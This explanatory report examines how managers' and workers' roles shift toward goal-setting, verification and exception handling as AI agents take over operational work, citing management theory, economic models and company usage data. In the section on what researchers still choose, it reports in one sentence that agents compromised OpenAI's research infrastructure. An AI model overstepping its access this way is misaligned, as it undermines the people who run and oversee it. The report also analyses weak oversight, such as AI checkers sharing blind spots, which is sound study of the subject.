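# Human roles in mixed human–AI organisations: purpose, authority and resource allocation

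## What do managers do, and what changes when AI agents do the work?

A mixed human–AI organisation is one in which people and AI agents both hold defined tasks. Agents might answer customers, write software or process insurance claims, while people set the agents' goals, decide what the agents may do, pay for their computing, check their output and take responsibility for the results. Managers have long carried out most of these duties for human staff, and writers on management have tried to describe them since at least the 1930s, so the subject draws on the study of organisations as much as on computer science.

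### From tool to agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a goal, plans steps towards it and acts through other programs, known as tools, with limited human input. The OECD explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives much the same definition, but keeps the term "agentic AI" for several agents that coordinate, split a task between them and pursue it over long periods with little supervision.

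The familiar chatbot takes a single action, which is to answer a question. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, contrast it with systems that can also fetch records, send emails or execute financial transactions to reach a result. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) makes the same distinction with an example from investment, where a language model can explain a trading strategy but an agent can place the trades. Someone using a tool chooses each step, while someone who gives an agent a task chooses the result and the limits and leaves most of the steps to the software.

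Instructing an agent looks much like delegating to a person. Schneier and Sanders found that the advice on coordinating agents published by the AI company Anthropic resembled a manual for new managers: it recommended giving a clear objective, specifying the output, saying which tools to use and setting boundaries. When the objective is vague, both agents and people tend to produce material nobody can use.

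How much an agent can do is separate from how much it does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator, which can run all day without supervision and still do very little in the world. Another agent may have many tools but stop to ask its user before acting. An organisation that takes on an agent has to decide both what it can do and how much it may do without asking, and neither follows automatically from how capable the underlying model is.

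### Two accounts of the manager's job

Chester Barnard ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company before writing *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). According to EBSCO's *Barnard Publishes The Functions of the Executive*, executives of the time worked largely by intuition and had few formal analyses of their work to consult. Barnard started from cooperation, arguing that an organisation exists when two or more people consciously coordinate what they do, which requires a common purpose, a willingness to contribute and a way to communicate.

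The executive's functions follow from those needs. The first is to maintain the system of communication by defining positions, filling them and keeping the lines between them short and known. The second is to secure people's effort by bringing them into the organisation and giving them reasons to keep contributing, from pay to persuasion. (Barnard thought that even an order carries authority only if the person receiving it accepts it.) The third is to formulate the organisation's purpose and break it into parts, so that each unit has a local aim derived from the general one.

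Barnard separated all this from the organisation's ordinary output, and called executive work "the specialized work of maintaining the organization in operation". The distinction depends on the activity, not the job title, so a manager who processes a few cases for a sick colleague is not doing executive work at that time. Barnard also thought that decisions made under actual conditions keep refining an organisation's purpose, so it is not simply set at the top. An organisation may have to change its purpose when conditions turn out differently from what its leaders supposed.

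As a doctoral student at MIT in the 1960s, Henry Mintzberg observed five chief executives for a week each, timing their activities with a stopwatch. They headed a consulting firm, a teaching hospital, a school system, a technology firm and a consumer-goods manufacturer. He published the findings in the book *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973) and presented them to a wider readership in *The Manager's Job* (1975).

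Half of the executives' activities lasted less than nine minutes, and only a tenth lasted more than an hour. They spent 78 per cent of their time in conversation, but only one of their 368 conversations was unrelated to a specific issue and could count as general planning. The pace was faster lower down the hierarchy. *The Manager's Job* cites a study of 56 American foremen who averaged 583 activities in an eight-hour shift.

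Out of these observations Mintzberg drew ten roles in three groups:

- Interpersonal: the figurehead performs ceremonial duties, the leader hires, trains and motivates staff, and the liaison keeps up contacts outside the chain of command.
- Informational: the monitor gathers news, the disseminator passes it to subordinates, and the spokesman passes it to outsiders and to those who control the unit.
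- Decisional: the entrepreneur starts changes, the disturbance handler deals with crises, the resource allocator decides who gets what, and the negotiator bargains with other parties.

The groups form a chain in which formal authority gives a manager status, status brings contacts, contacts bring information, and information makes decisions possible. Mintzberg concluded that removing any one role would leave the job incomplete. A manager without outside contacts, for instance, will soon make decisions that ignore outside conditions. As resource allocator, a manager not only sets budgets but also schedules their own time, divides work within the unit, and approves important decisions before anyone carries them out.

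Five chief executives observed for a week each are a weak basis for a general theory, though Mintzberg added studies of other managers, from hospital administrators to street gang leaders. In *Rounding out the Manager's Job*, he later expressed discouragement with lists of managerial roles, including his 1973 list, because a list does not show how the parts of the job interact. That interaction matters a great deal in mixed organisations. If managers get their information from constant contact with the people doing the work, handing that work to software may deprive them of some of what they need to make decisions. Managers in these studies also set goals and allocated resources in short periods between interruptions, and it is not obvious that they would plan more reflectively if they no longer had routine work.

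### The invoice desk

A hypothetical company has an invoice desk with a manager and eight clerks. The clerks handle 2,000 supplier invoices a week, or 250 each. They match each invoice against the purchase order and the delivery record, then route it to whoever must approve the payment.

Matching and routing are operational work because they process individual cases within goals and rules that somebody has already set. Upstream work comes before operations and governs them. At the desk, it includes deciding which suppliers to pay first when cash is short, who may approve a large payment and how many clerks to employ. Checking a finished match is a third kind of work, verification, which comes after the operational work and establishes whether the output is correct and does what was wanted.

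Purpose is what an organisation is for, including how it trades its aims off against each other. The payments desk, for example, should pay suppliers promptly, keep cash in the company and catch fraud, and more of one can mean less of another. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. The manager may hold it over a disputed payment even when a clerk knows the case better.

Legitimacy is the judgement that a decision, or whoever makes it, is rightful and ought to be accepted. A supplier may put up with a late payment under a known rule but object to the same delay when nobody can say who chose it. Accountability means having to explain a result and bear its consequences, as the manager does when the desk pays an invoice twice. Stewardship means looking after a purpose or a resource on behalf of others and answering to them for it, as the manager does with the company money that the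 desk pays out.

Now suppose agents take over the matching and routing. They prepare each invoice for payment but do not pay it, and they pass a case to a person when the documents do not match.

| Manager's task | With eight clerks | With agents matching and routing |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning shifts and covering absences | A weekly chore | Vanishes for this work |
| Training and motivating clerks | Continual | Shrinks with the number of clerks |
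| Checking exceptions | Clerks settle most; the manager sees the hard ones | Grows: unmatched cases arrive in a queue, and someone must also sample the matched ones |
| Setting payment priorities | Partly habit: clerks know which small suppliers cannot wait | Becomes explicit: a written order of priority |
| Setting spending limits | Custom and job title | Becomes explicit: a ceiling on what an agent may prepare without approval, and another on its computing costs |
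| Deciding who may override | A clerk asks across the room | Becomes explicit: named people with the right to stop or reverse an agent |
| Dealing with suppliers and the finance director | The manager's job | Remains, with questions about the agents added |

Checking the agents' work can use up much of the time they save. If they pass on one invoice in twenty, people receive 100 difficult cases a week. Reviewing the other 1,900 at three minutes each would take 95 hours, which would occupy more than two full-time staff. So someone has to decide how many of the apparently correct matches to check, and which ones. Although this decision is about checking, it is upstream work because it allocates attention and accepts a certain risk of error.

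Managers carry much of what they know in their heads, and passing it on takes a long time. Mintzberg's *The Manager's Job* describes a "dilemma of delegation" in which managers either do too much themselves or hand work to people without briefing them properly. Eight clerks who sit near the manager pick up much of the missing briefing by listening and asking. An agent works from its instructions, the records it can reach and what its model learned in training, which is why tasks become explicit. If the rule about small suppliers exists only as a habit, it may be lost in the handover.

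Adopting agents won't necessarily lead organisations to write their rules down, though. An agent could learn the clerks' habits, good and bad, from old payment records, even if nobody at the desk ever chose those habits. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on how software teams set requirements, finds that current practice does not specify what an agent may do, how closely people oversee it or at what level someone governs it. It proposes that teams write two documents, one justifying the use of an agent when simpler software might do, and the other setting out the terms of delegation as a graduated policy.

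### Upstream, downstream or out

The thesis to be tested is that as agents take over operations, people will shift their effort to purpose, authority and resource allocation. *Organizing Intelligence* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes a similar shift by comparing less and more capable agents. A person working with less capable agents stays involved in the input, the process and the output, while a person working with more capable ones sets the goal and may choose to manage particular steps, such as economic transactions. The comparison sketches where the technology is going and includes no measurements of what managers do. Gonzalez also heads organisational AI research at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the success of agents.

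Less flatteringly, people may mostly become checkers. Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles for the user of an agent, and the invoice desk could adopt any of them. As an operator, a clerk does the matching and calls on the agent for help. As a collaborator, the clerk shares the invoices with the agent and can take over its cases. As a consultant, the clerk gives advice and preferences while the agent runs the process. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature, and an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency stop. The checking scenario fits the approver role, and Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep that role from turning into rubber-stamping.

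Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, addresses the same danger through work design. A well-designed task is complete, meaning that one person or team prepares, plans and carries it out and controls the result. Handing parts of it to AI can create new human sub-tasks as well as remove old ones, so people need not be left with only marginal tasks. But Herrmann treats this as something organisations have to bring about, and warns against arrangements that fail to do so. A clerk who spends the week clearing 100 mismatches, with no say in the rules that produced them, is doing only a fragment of the old job.

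The other competing possibility is that agents take over the upstream work too. They already do some of what managers do. In Claude Research, an Anthropic product that Schneier and Sanders describe, a lead agent divides a question among subordinate agents and can order another round of work, up to a limit, if it judges the results inadequate. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or another AI system, so their definition doesn't reserve goal-setting for people. At the invoice desk, an agent might forecast the company's cash, propose the payment priorities and recommend its own spending limit, leaving the manager to sign off.

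The three outcomes can coexist, and the choice of measure affects which one seems most common. A manager may spend an afternoon setting the spending limit and the rest of the month handling exceptions. That manager is a checker if we count hours, but works upstream if we count decisions that bind everyone else. Headcount matters too, because the desk employed nine people and does not need that many to set payment priorities. The remaining work could therefore move upstream while most of the clerks move elsewhere.

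## Why would people move from doing work to setting goals and checking results?

Well before AI agents existed, economists had explained why some people in an organisation do the work while others deal with what goes wrong. Their explanation starts from the fact that an expert can work on only one problem at a time, so an organisation gains by leaving the easy problems to other people. Several recent models add AI agents to this explanation. They give good reasons to expect people to spend more time handling exceptions and checking results, but weaker reasons to expect them to spend more time setting goals.

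### Knowledge hierarchies

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, asked how a firm should spread knowledge among its staff when it is hard to find the person who can solve a given problem. His answer was a hierarchy in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, describing the specialist's kind of job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

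The span of control, meaning the number of workers one manager supervises, follows from a little arithmetic. Suppose each worker takes on one problem per period and solves a share p of them alone. The remaining share, 1 − p, goes to the manager, and each question uses up a fraction h of the manager's period. Each worker therefore costs the manager h(1 − p) of a period, and a manager with no time to spare can support n workers, where

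n = 1 / (h(1 − p))

As an invented example, let h = 0.2 and p = 0.75. Each worker then takes up 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the manager's period, so n = 20. Raising p to 0.9 through training widens the span to 50, while halving h instead, through a quicker way of asking questions, widens it to 40.

*Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, reported that early empirical work had so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications, though that work predates AI agents. The simple formula also assumes that workers know when they have failed and ask for help when they need it. Whatever they don't send upwards is therefore correct, and nobody has to check it.

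### Agents in place of workers

AI agents can return a wrong answer that looks like a right one, so the manager has to review output as well as answer questions. If the manager reviews a share s of the output and each review takes a fraction v of a period, the formula becomes

n = 1 / (h(1 − p) + sv)

Suppose agents replace the workers and solve 90 per cent of problems alone, so p = 0.9. A question still takes 0.2 of the manager's period, and a review takes 0.1. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the agents' output is wrong without warning, and that a review catches every error in the work it covers. That last assumption is optimistic, since human reviewers miss some errors.

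| Arrangement (invented figures) | Manager's time per worker or agent | Span of control | Unseen errors per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no review | 0.05 | 20 | Assumed none |
| Agents, no review | 0.02 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Agents, 20% of output reviewed | 0.04 | 25 | 1 |
| Agents, all output reviewed | 0.12 | About 8 | 0 |

The agents are better than the workers at solving problems alone, but a manager who reviews all their output can supervise fewer than half as many agents as workers and spends five-sixths of the time checking. The span returns to 20 only when the manager reviews no more than 30 per cent of the output. Making the agents more capable has a limited effect, because even if they never asked a question, a manager who reviewed everything could supervise only 10 of them, which is 1/v.

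Moving from full review to a 20 per cent sample lets one person oversee about 17 more agents, but lets through about one error per period. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, which differs between a misfiled receipt and a wrong dose of medicine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise suggests that the right number of agents per overseer depends on the goal, the domain and how much reliability matters relative to cost. It adds that organisations need to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue.

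The share of work that people review may change abruptly as agents improve. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check, and who redoes any task in which a check finds an error. Because checking takes effort, a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can change the worker's best choice from doing the work alone to delegating with checks, or to delegating without checks.

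### Which tasks go to agents, and where people go next

A firm has to decide which tasks to hand to AI agents before it can decide what people will do next. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) propose giving a task to an agent when the agent's cost, including an allowance for risk, is lower than a person's. The allowance covers mistakes, absence and turnover for people, and unreliability, regulatory breaches and reputational damage for agents.

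Suppose a person costs 10 per batch of work and carries a risk of 2, while an agent costs 3 and carries a risk of 6. A firm that counts each unit of risk as one unit of cost compares totals of 12 and 9 and picks the agent. If it counts risk double, the totals are 14 and 15, and it keeps the person. In the basic model, the whole task goes to whichever has the lower total, so a small change in costs can move all of it at once.

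Banerjee and colleagues also assume that extra capability costs no more in an AI agent than extra skill does in a person, and that a firm can spread the cost of training an AI system over many uses. Under these assumptions, AI can flatten a hierarchy and widen managers' spans of control, but only if the firm can remove a layer of managers without raising its costs. If AI errors on a task carried heavy penalties, the firm would give the task to people instead. A rule requiring some human involvement would also keep people in the task.

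The model does not cover how staff refer hard problems upwards or who has the right to decide. It also does not limit agents to operational work. If an agent could set a department's priorities at a lower risk-adjusted cost than the department's manager, the same rule would assign that task to the agent too.

Ide and Talamàs examine which roles people move into. In their model, people differ in knowledge, measured as the share of problems each can solve. The less knowledgeable become workers, and the more knowledgeable become "solvers", who help with problems the workers cannot solve. Computing power can be turned into any number of AI agents, all with the same knowledge, and each agent is a perfect substitute for a person who knows as much. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time, but there is always more work than people and agents together can do.

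Whether people move into or out of routine work depends on how much the AI agents know. Agents with the knowledge of a pre-AI worker, which Ide and Talamàs call basic AI, make routine labour cheap. Firms then want more solvers to support that labour, so the most knowledgeable workers become solvers. Agents with the knowledge of a pre-AI solver, called advanced AI, make expert help cheap instead. Firms then want more workers to use that help, so the least knowledgeable solvers move into routine work.

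One numerical illustration spreads knowledge evenly across the population and assumes that each question takes half of a solver's time. Before AI, people who can solve more than about 76 per cent of problems become solvers, and the rest are workers. AI agents that solve 42.5 per cent of problems count as basic and move people from work into solving, while agents that solve 85 per cent count as advanced and move people from solving back into work. People in an occupation could therefore be promoted out of routine work for a few years and then sent back to it as the agents improve. The same system could also count as basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one, where people need less knowledge to become solvers.

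In this model, not everyone benefits when people move from doing work to supervising it. When AI is basic, the most knowledgeable solvers switch to supervising AI agents, so the people who remain workers get help from less knowledgeable solvers and produce less. Ide and Talamàs find that when AI can only advise, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, because they get help without competing with agents for routine work, though total output is lower than with autonomous agents.

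Even the workers who move up change roles less than this report's thesis requires. They become solvers, who handle cases that others have passed up but don't decide what the organisation should work on. Ide and Talamàs state that their model does not explain where production opportunities come from. It also leaves out undetected errors, so nobody in it spends time checking.

### Errors that look correct

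*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) centres its model on AI errors that only someone with knowledge of the field can spot. The firm in the model has workers and experts, and the experts can solve every problem. AI takes over the easier tasks but gets some of them wrong. The firm requires workers to check every AI output and redo the faulty ones, so they go from doing the easier tasks to checking AI's work on them.

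Automation is worthwhile only if checking a task, plus the expected time spent redoing it, takes less time than doing it from scratch. In one of the paper's illustrations, checking takes 0.4 of the time needed to do a task and redoing takes 0.8. Because checking is quick here, automating the easiest tasks saves labour as long as the AI gets fewer than three in four of them wrong. This condition is harder to meet as AI takes on harder tasks, because the firm then has to pay for workers who know enough to check them.

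The model also explains why the span of control can narrow before it widens. Xu and colleagues measure the span as human workers per expert, not agents per manager. At first AI reduces the number of workers the firm needs, but the experts receive almost as many hard questions as before, so each expert has fewer workers. Later the firm hires workers who know more, partly because it has fewer to pay and partly because they must be able to check the AI's harder work. Those workers ask fewer questions, so the firm needs fewer experts and the span widens.

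The dip can be small. With the wage and time values from the same illustration and an AI error rate of 10 per cent, the formulas give about 3.4 workers per expert before AI. The ratio falls to about 3.25 when AI handles the easiest 35 per cent of tasks, then rises to 5.8 when it handles 80 per cent. If AI becomes capable and reliable enough, the expert layer disappears and the firm consists entirely of highly knowledgeable workers who check the AI and do what it cannot.

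Other uses of AI reverse parts of this result. If the firm gives workers an AI assistant for problems beyond their own knowledge, the workers cannot check its answers, so the experts have to. The firm then hires less knowledgeable workers and keeps its experts. The amount of checking also depends on Xu and colleagues' assumption that the firm checks everything. A firm that checked only a sample would need fewer people to do the checking.

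### What people can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, drop the assumption that firms always check. They compare two costs for each task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on human time, and in their model it is

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether a task was done right. A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often judge a result before the outcome is known. At the invoice desk, a wrong payment might come to light in a month, when a supplier complains, while a bad choice of supplier might take three years to become apparent. For the same checker, the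 formula puts the cost of verifying the choice of supplier at 36 times the cost of verifying the payment.

A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a person's wage, and it can afford to verify the task when the cost is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for a check. Together the two tests sort tasks into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
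|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: agents do the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: agents can do the work, but checking it costs more than the firm will pay |
| Costly to automate | Human artisan zone: people do work that others can check | Pure tacit zone: people do work that others cannot readily check |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but doesn't by itself move them from right to left. Catalini and colleagues conclude that human capacity to verify becomes the limit on useful output. They expect firms to adopt a sandwich structure, in which people set the intent, machines carry it out, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. This model comes closest to the shift this report is testing. But people don't move into checking in the runaway risk zone, because nobody pays them to do it. A firm there may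 find it profitable to use agents without checking their work, since it keeps the gains while others bear part of the harm.

Better monitoring gives firms feedback sooner and lets them afford to check more work. Rules that make firms pay for their agents' errors also make them willing to spend more on verification. Firms can use AI to check AI at an apparently low cost, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the checking system may miss the same errors as the system it checks. Measured verification would then rise while the output drifts further from what people wanted.

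However, part of the argument for a lasting human role depends on how verification is defined. When a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes an automatic test for software, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution. Human verification is then whatever remains after automation, so no amount of automated checking could count against the claim that verification stays human. It would be more useful to know how much checking remains for people, but the model does not measure this.

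Catalini and colleagues also disagree with earlier work by Agrawal and colleagues, who see AI as a tool that makes flexible human judgement more valuable as the tool improves. Catalini and colleagues argue that judgement can be automated too, once its results provide enough data for a system to learn from. On that view, experts who judge hard cases may be producing the training data for systems that later replace them.

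### If AI makes goals and checks cheaper too

The case for people moving from doing work to setting goals and checking results relies on execution, goals and checks being complements, which are inputs that work best together. If useful output needs all three and execution becomes cheap, an extra hour spent on goals or checks adds more than it did before. This holds only while people remain the cheapest source of goals and checks. If AI lowers the cost of all three, human time may no longer be what limits output.

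In the earlier example, suppose a second AI system checks the agents' output first and cuts the manager's review time from 0.1 of a period to 0.02. The manager can then review everything and still supervise 25 agents, the same number as with a 20 per cent sample. If AI also prepares the hard questions so well that each takes 0.04 of a period instead of 0.2, the span rises to about 42. But if the checking system shares the agents' blind spots and leads the manager to pass half of the wrong outputs, about 0.6 errors per period would get through with 25 agents, and the manager would believe there were none.

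*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) examines how far such savings can go. Farach works at Microsoft, which sells AI agents. In the model, each team member takes up some of the manager's time, and AI reduces that time towards a floor, f. The floor is the time needed for consequential decisions whose alternatives nobody can easily try out first, such as an editor's decision to run a contested story. A manager's span, the number of team members they can manage, cannot exceed 1/f. If each team member takes up 0.05 of a period of the manager's time today and the floor is 0.01, the span can grow from 20 to almost 100. If the floor is zero, the span can grow without limit, and the organisation needs fewer and fewer managers for a given amount of work.

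So the number of people who stay upstream depends heavily on the floor, which Farach assumes and nobody has measured. Farach says that applying the model to people who supervise agents would need a separate test. The floor could reflect uncertainty, differences in judgement or the need for someone to be accountable, and some of these may outlast others as AI improves. Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues that tests AI models at points where work could go in different directions. The models averaged 62.3 per cent accuracy when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0 per cent when it would emerge only after substantial further work. Decisions of the second kind look hard for AI today, though cheap experiments can sometimes provide the evidence before the decision is made. For example, if an agent can build and test five versions of a product, there is less need for someone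 to pick the right one in advance.

Contract theory gives the best reason to expect that setting goals will keep taking human effort. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the goals people give AI agents to contracts, which can never cover every situation. An agent may pursue a goal very effectively, but people cannot be sure it is the goal they intended. Someone therefore has to notice the gaps and fill them, and an agent that does more on its own will probably run into more of them. Agents could help by asking about unclear cases or drafting the rules themselves. A manager who approves a draft still has a say in the goal, but may spend only minutes on it instead of the days it would have taken to write.

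None of these models treats setting an organisation's goals as an activity that requires its own resources. Ide and Talamàs take the opportunities for work as given, Xu and colleagues assume that problems arrive at the firm, and Banerjee and colleagues start from an existing task. Catalini and colleagues include steering, but group it with verification as a single category of human time. The models therefore give much stronger support to the idea that people will move to handling exceptions and checking results than to the idea that they will move to setting goals.

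We can also learn more from the models about what the remaining people do than about how many remain. In the invented example, a firm with 1,000 workers needs 50 managers, for a total of 1,050 people. If 1,000 agents do the work instead, the firm needs about 120 people to review everything they produce, or 40 to review a fifth of it. Keeping all 1,050 people busy supervising agents at the lower rate of review would require about 26 times as much work. Ide and Talamàs avoid this problem by assuming that there is always more work to do. When they drop that assumption and let computing capacity exceed the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and only the most knowledgeable people keep their jobs, solving the problems the AI cannot solve.

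## How have jobs and management structures changed so far?

Usage records allow a partial test of the economists' prediction. Most of these records cover software development and AI research, where people took up agents early, and most come from companies that sell agents. In these records, people still make most of the choices about what to do, and agents make most of those about how to do it. There is less evidence on managers, and it is older. American companies began trimming management in 2022, before the current generation of AI products, so AI cannot be the only cause.

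### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and classified them as planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

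The two percentages are shares of separate lists, and one list may be much longer than the other. If a session contains 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a user who matches the averages makes 7 of the planning decisions and 8 of the execution decisions. That is 15 of the 50, with slightly more about execution than planning. The method also gives every decision the same weight, whether it concerns the purpose of a product or the order in which to fix two bugs.

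In a typical session, the user and Claude take about four turns each, and Claude takes around ten actions per instruction, such as reading a file or running a test. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions. People who hand over the planning therefore tend to let Claude work for longer between instructions.

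These figures only partly support the idea that people move upstream. A programmer without an agent makes all the planning and execution decisions, so the study shows that users handed over much more of the execution than of the planning. It doesn't show that they spend more time planning than they used to. The planning also concerns a single task. The user may be a junior programmer working through somebody else's list, in which case the organisation's goals were settled before the session began.

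### What expertise adds

Anthropic also had a model rate each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating drew on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. It applied to the task at hand and did not require programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python could rate as an expert by telling Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and noticing the month-end case it gets wrong.

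A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or finished code saved to the project. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on month, subject, kind of work and the user's broad occupational type, and that had similar estimated values.

| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated intermediate or above |
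|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, sessions that ran into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed with no code written, sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Experts do only a little better than intermediate users, so most of the benefit of knowing a subject comes from a working grasp of it. Training in programming matters less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that skill in directing people may carry over to directing AI agents, but also that managers may be more likely to say when they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

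Experts also get more work out of each instruction. An expert's prompt typically set off 12 actions, 140 per cent more than a novice's five. Much of this gap has to do with who the users are and what they work on. In a regression that controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the family of AI model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9 per cent more actions, or about 41 per cent more over the four steps from novice to expert.

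The findings about expertise also call for caution because the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. If Claude misunderstands a request and the user has to keep correcting it, the user may look less expert as well as less successful. Anthropic checked some of its classifications against automatic records and found, for example, that more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. That check supports the sorting of sessions by type of work more than the judgement of who made which decision, for which no comparable record exists. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code.

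The sample leaves out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person taking turns with it. Anthropic says this makes up a substantial share of activity. Including it would probably lower the human share of decisions, especially about execution, because nobody is there to make them while the agent runs. The 70 and 20 per cent figures therefore describe only people who chose to interact with one company's agent while it worked.

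Within that group, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent over the seven months. The share spent operating software rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and the combined share for writing and data analysis rose from about 10 to 20 per cent. The estimated value of the average session, based on what a freelancer would charge for the work, rose by 27 per cent. Some of these changes may reflect new kinds of users as well as existing users changing their habits.

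### How often researchers step in

Staff at AI companies use agents more heavily than most workers, so changes in their jobs may appear elsewhere later, though they also have unusual access to models and computing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) added up the running time of coding agents across the company's research organisation. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

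People still had to steer much of that work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. An agent could therefore work alone for most of a task and still need someone to notice that it had gone wrong.

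OpenAI published a second report on the question, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18. This time it estimated how often agents finished a task without intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents could still complete some of the remaining tasks with help.

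Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but at only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The mix of tasks changed over the period, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes, so the overall trend is harder to interpret.

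If a hypothetical team gave agents only those two types of work, agents would succeed about 36 per cent of the time when one task in five was monitoring, and about 57 per cent when three in five were, without any improvement in the agents. Learning which tasks to delegate is a human skill that benefits the team, but it is different from agents needing less supervision.

A researcher who supervises agents may now have several working at once. The Rundown AI reports that in October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at the same time. OpenAI's September figures counted subagents, which are started by other agents, so a researcher with four agents running may have fewer than four separate jobs to follow. Such counts are an imperfect measure of span of control, and they don't measure how carefully anyone reads the results.

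### What researchers still choose

OpenAI's September report states that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July, for example, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) In November, the company described humans as "still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

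OpenAI sorted AI agents' output by type of research task, using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The categories run from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the findings. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

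The amount of text is a poor measure of influence, though. An agent can recommend one of three experiments in a sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to run it. If the researcher accepts the recommendation without much thought, the agent has made the more important choice, but that choice will barely appear in the statistics.

The Rundown AI reports that, in interviews, OpenAI staff said people had come up with the ideas they looked at behind GPT-6 Astra. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. The same interviewees complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. A few interviews are weak evidence of a trend, since companies choose which findings to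 publish, but they suggest that the division between human planning and machine execution at OpenAI was already becoming less clear by the autumn.

Scientists outside the AI industry also consult AI on what to study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT under a plan for researchers. Shan and Chatterji work at OpenAI, and Liao is a paid contractor there. When scientists were exploring possible directions, they often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. Scientists followed up on about a third of requests to ask for clarification, checks or revisions, more often when the task called for more scientific expertise.

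Scientists may make the final choice of a research question even after an AI has influenced which questions they considered. A classifier that attributes a decision to whoever states it would label that choice as human. To measure the AI's influence, researchers would have to compare the questions that similar scientists choose with and without its suggestions.

### Tasks that agents lead

Anthropic has published a broader measure of delegation in its own research and development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how much of this work AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and where computing power goes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1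 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

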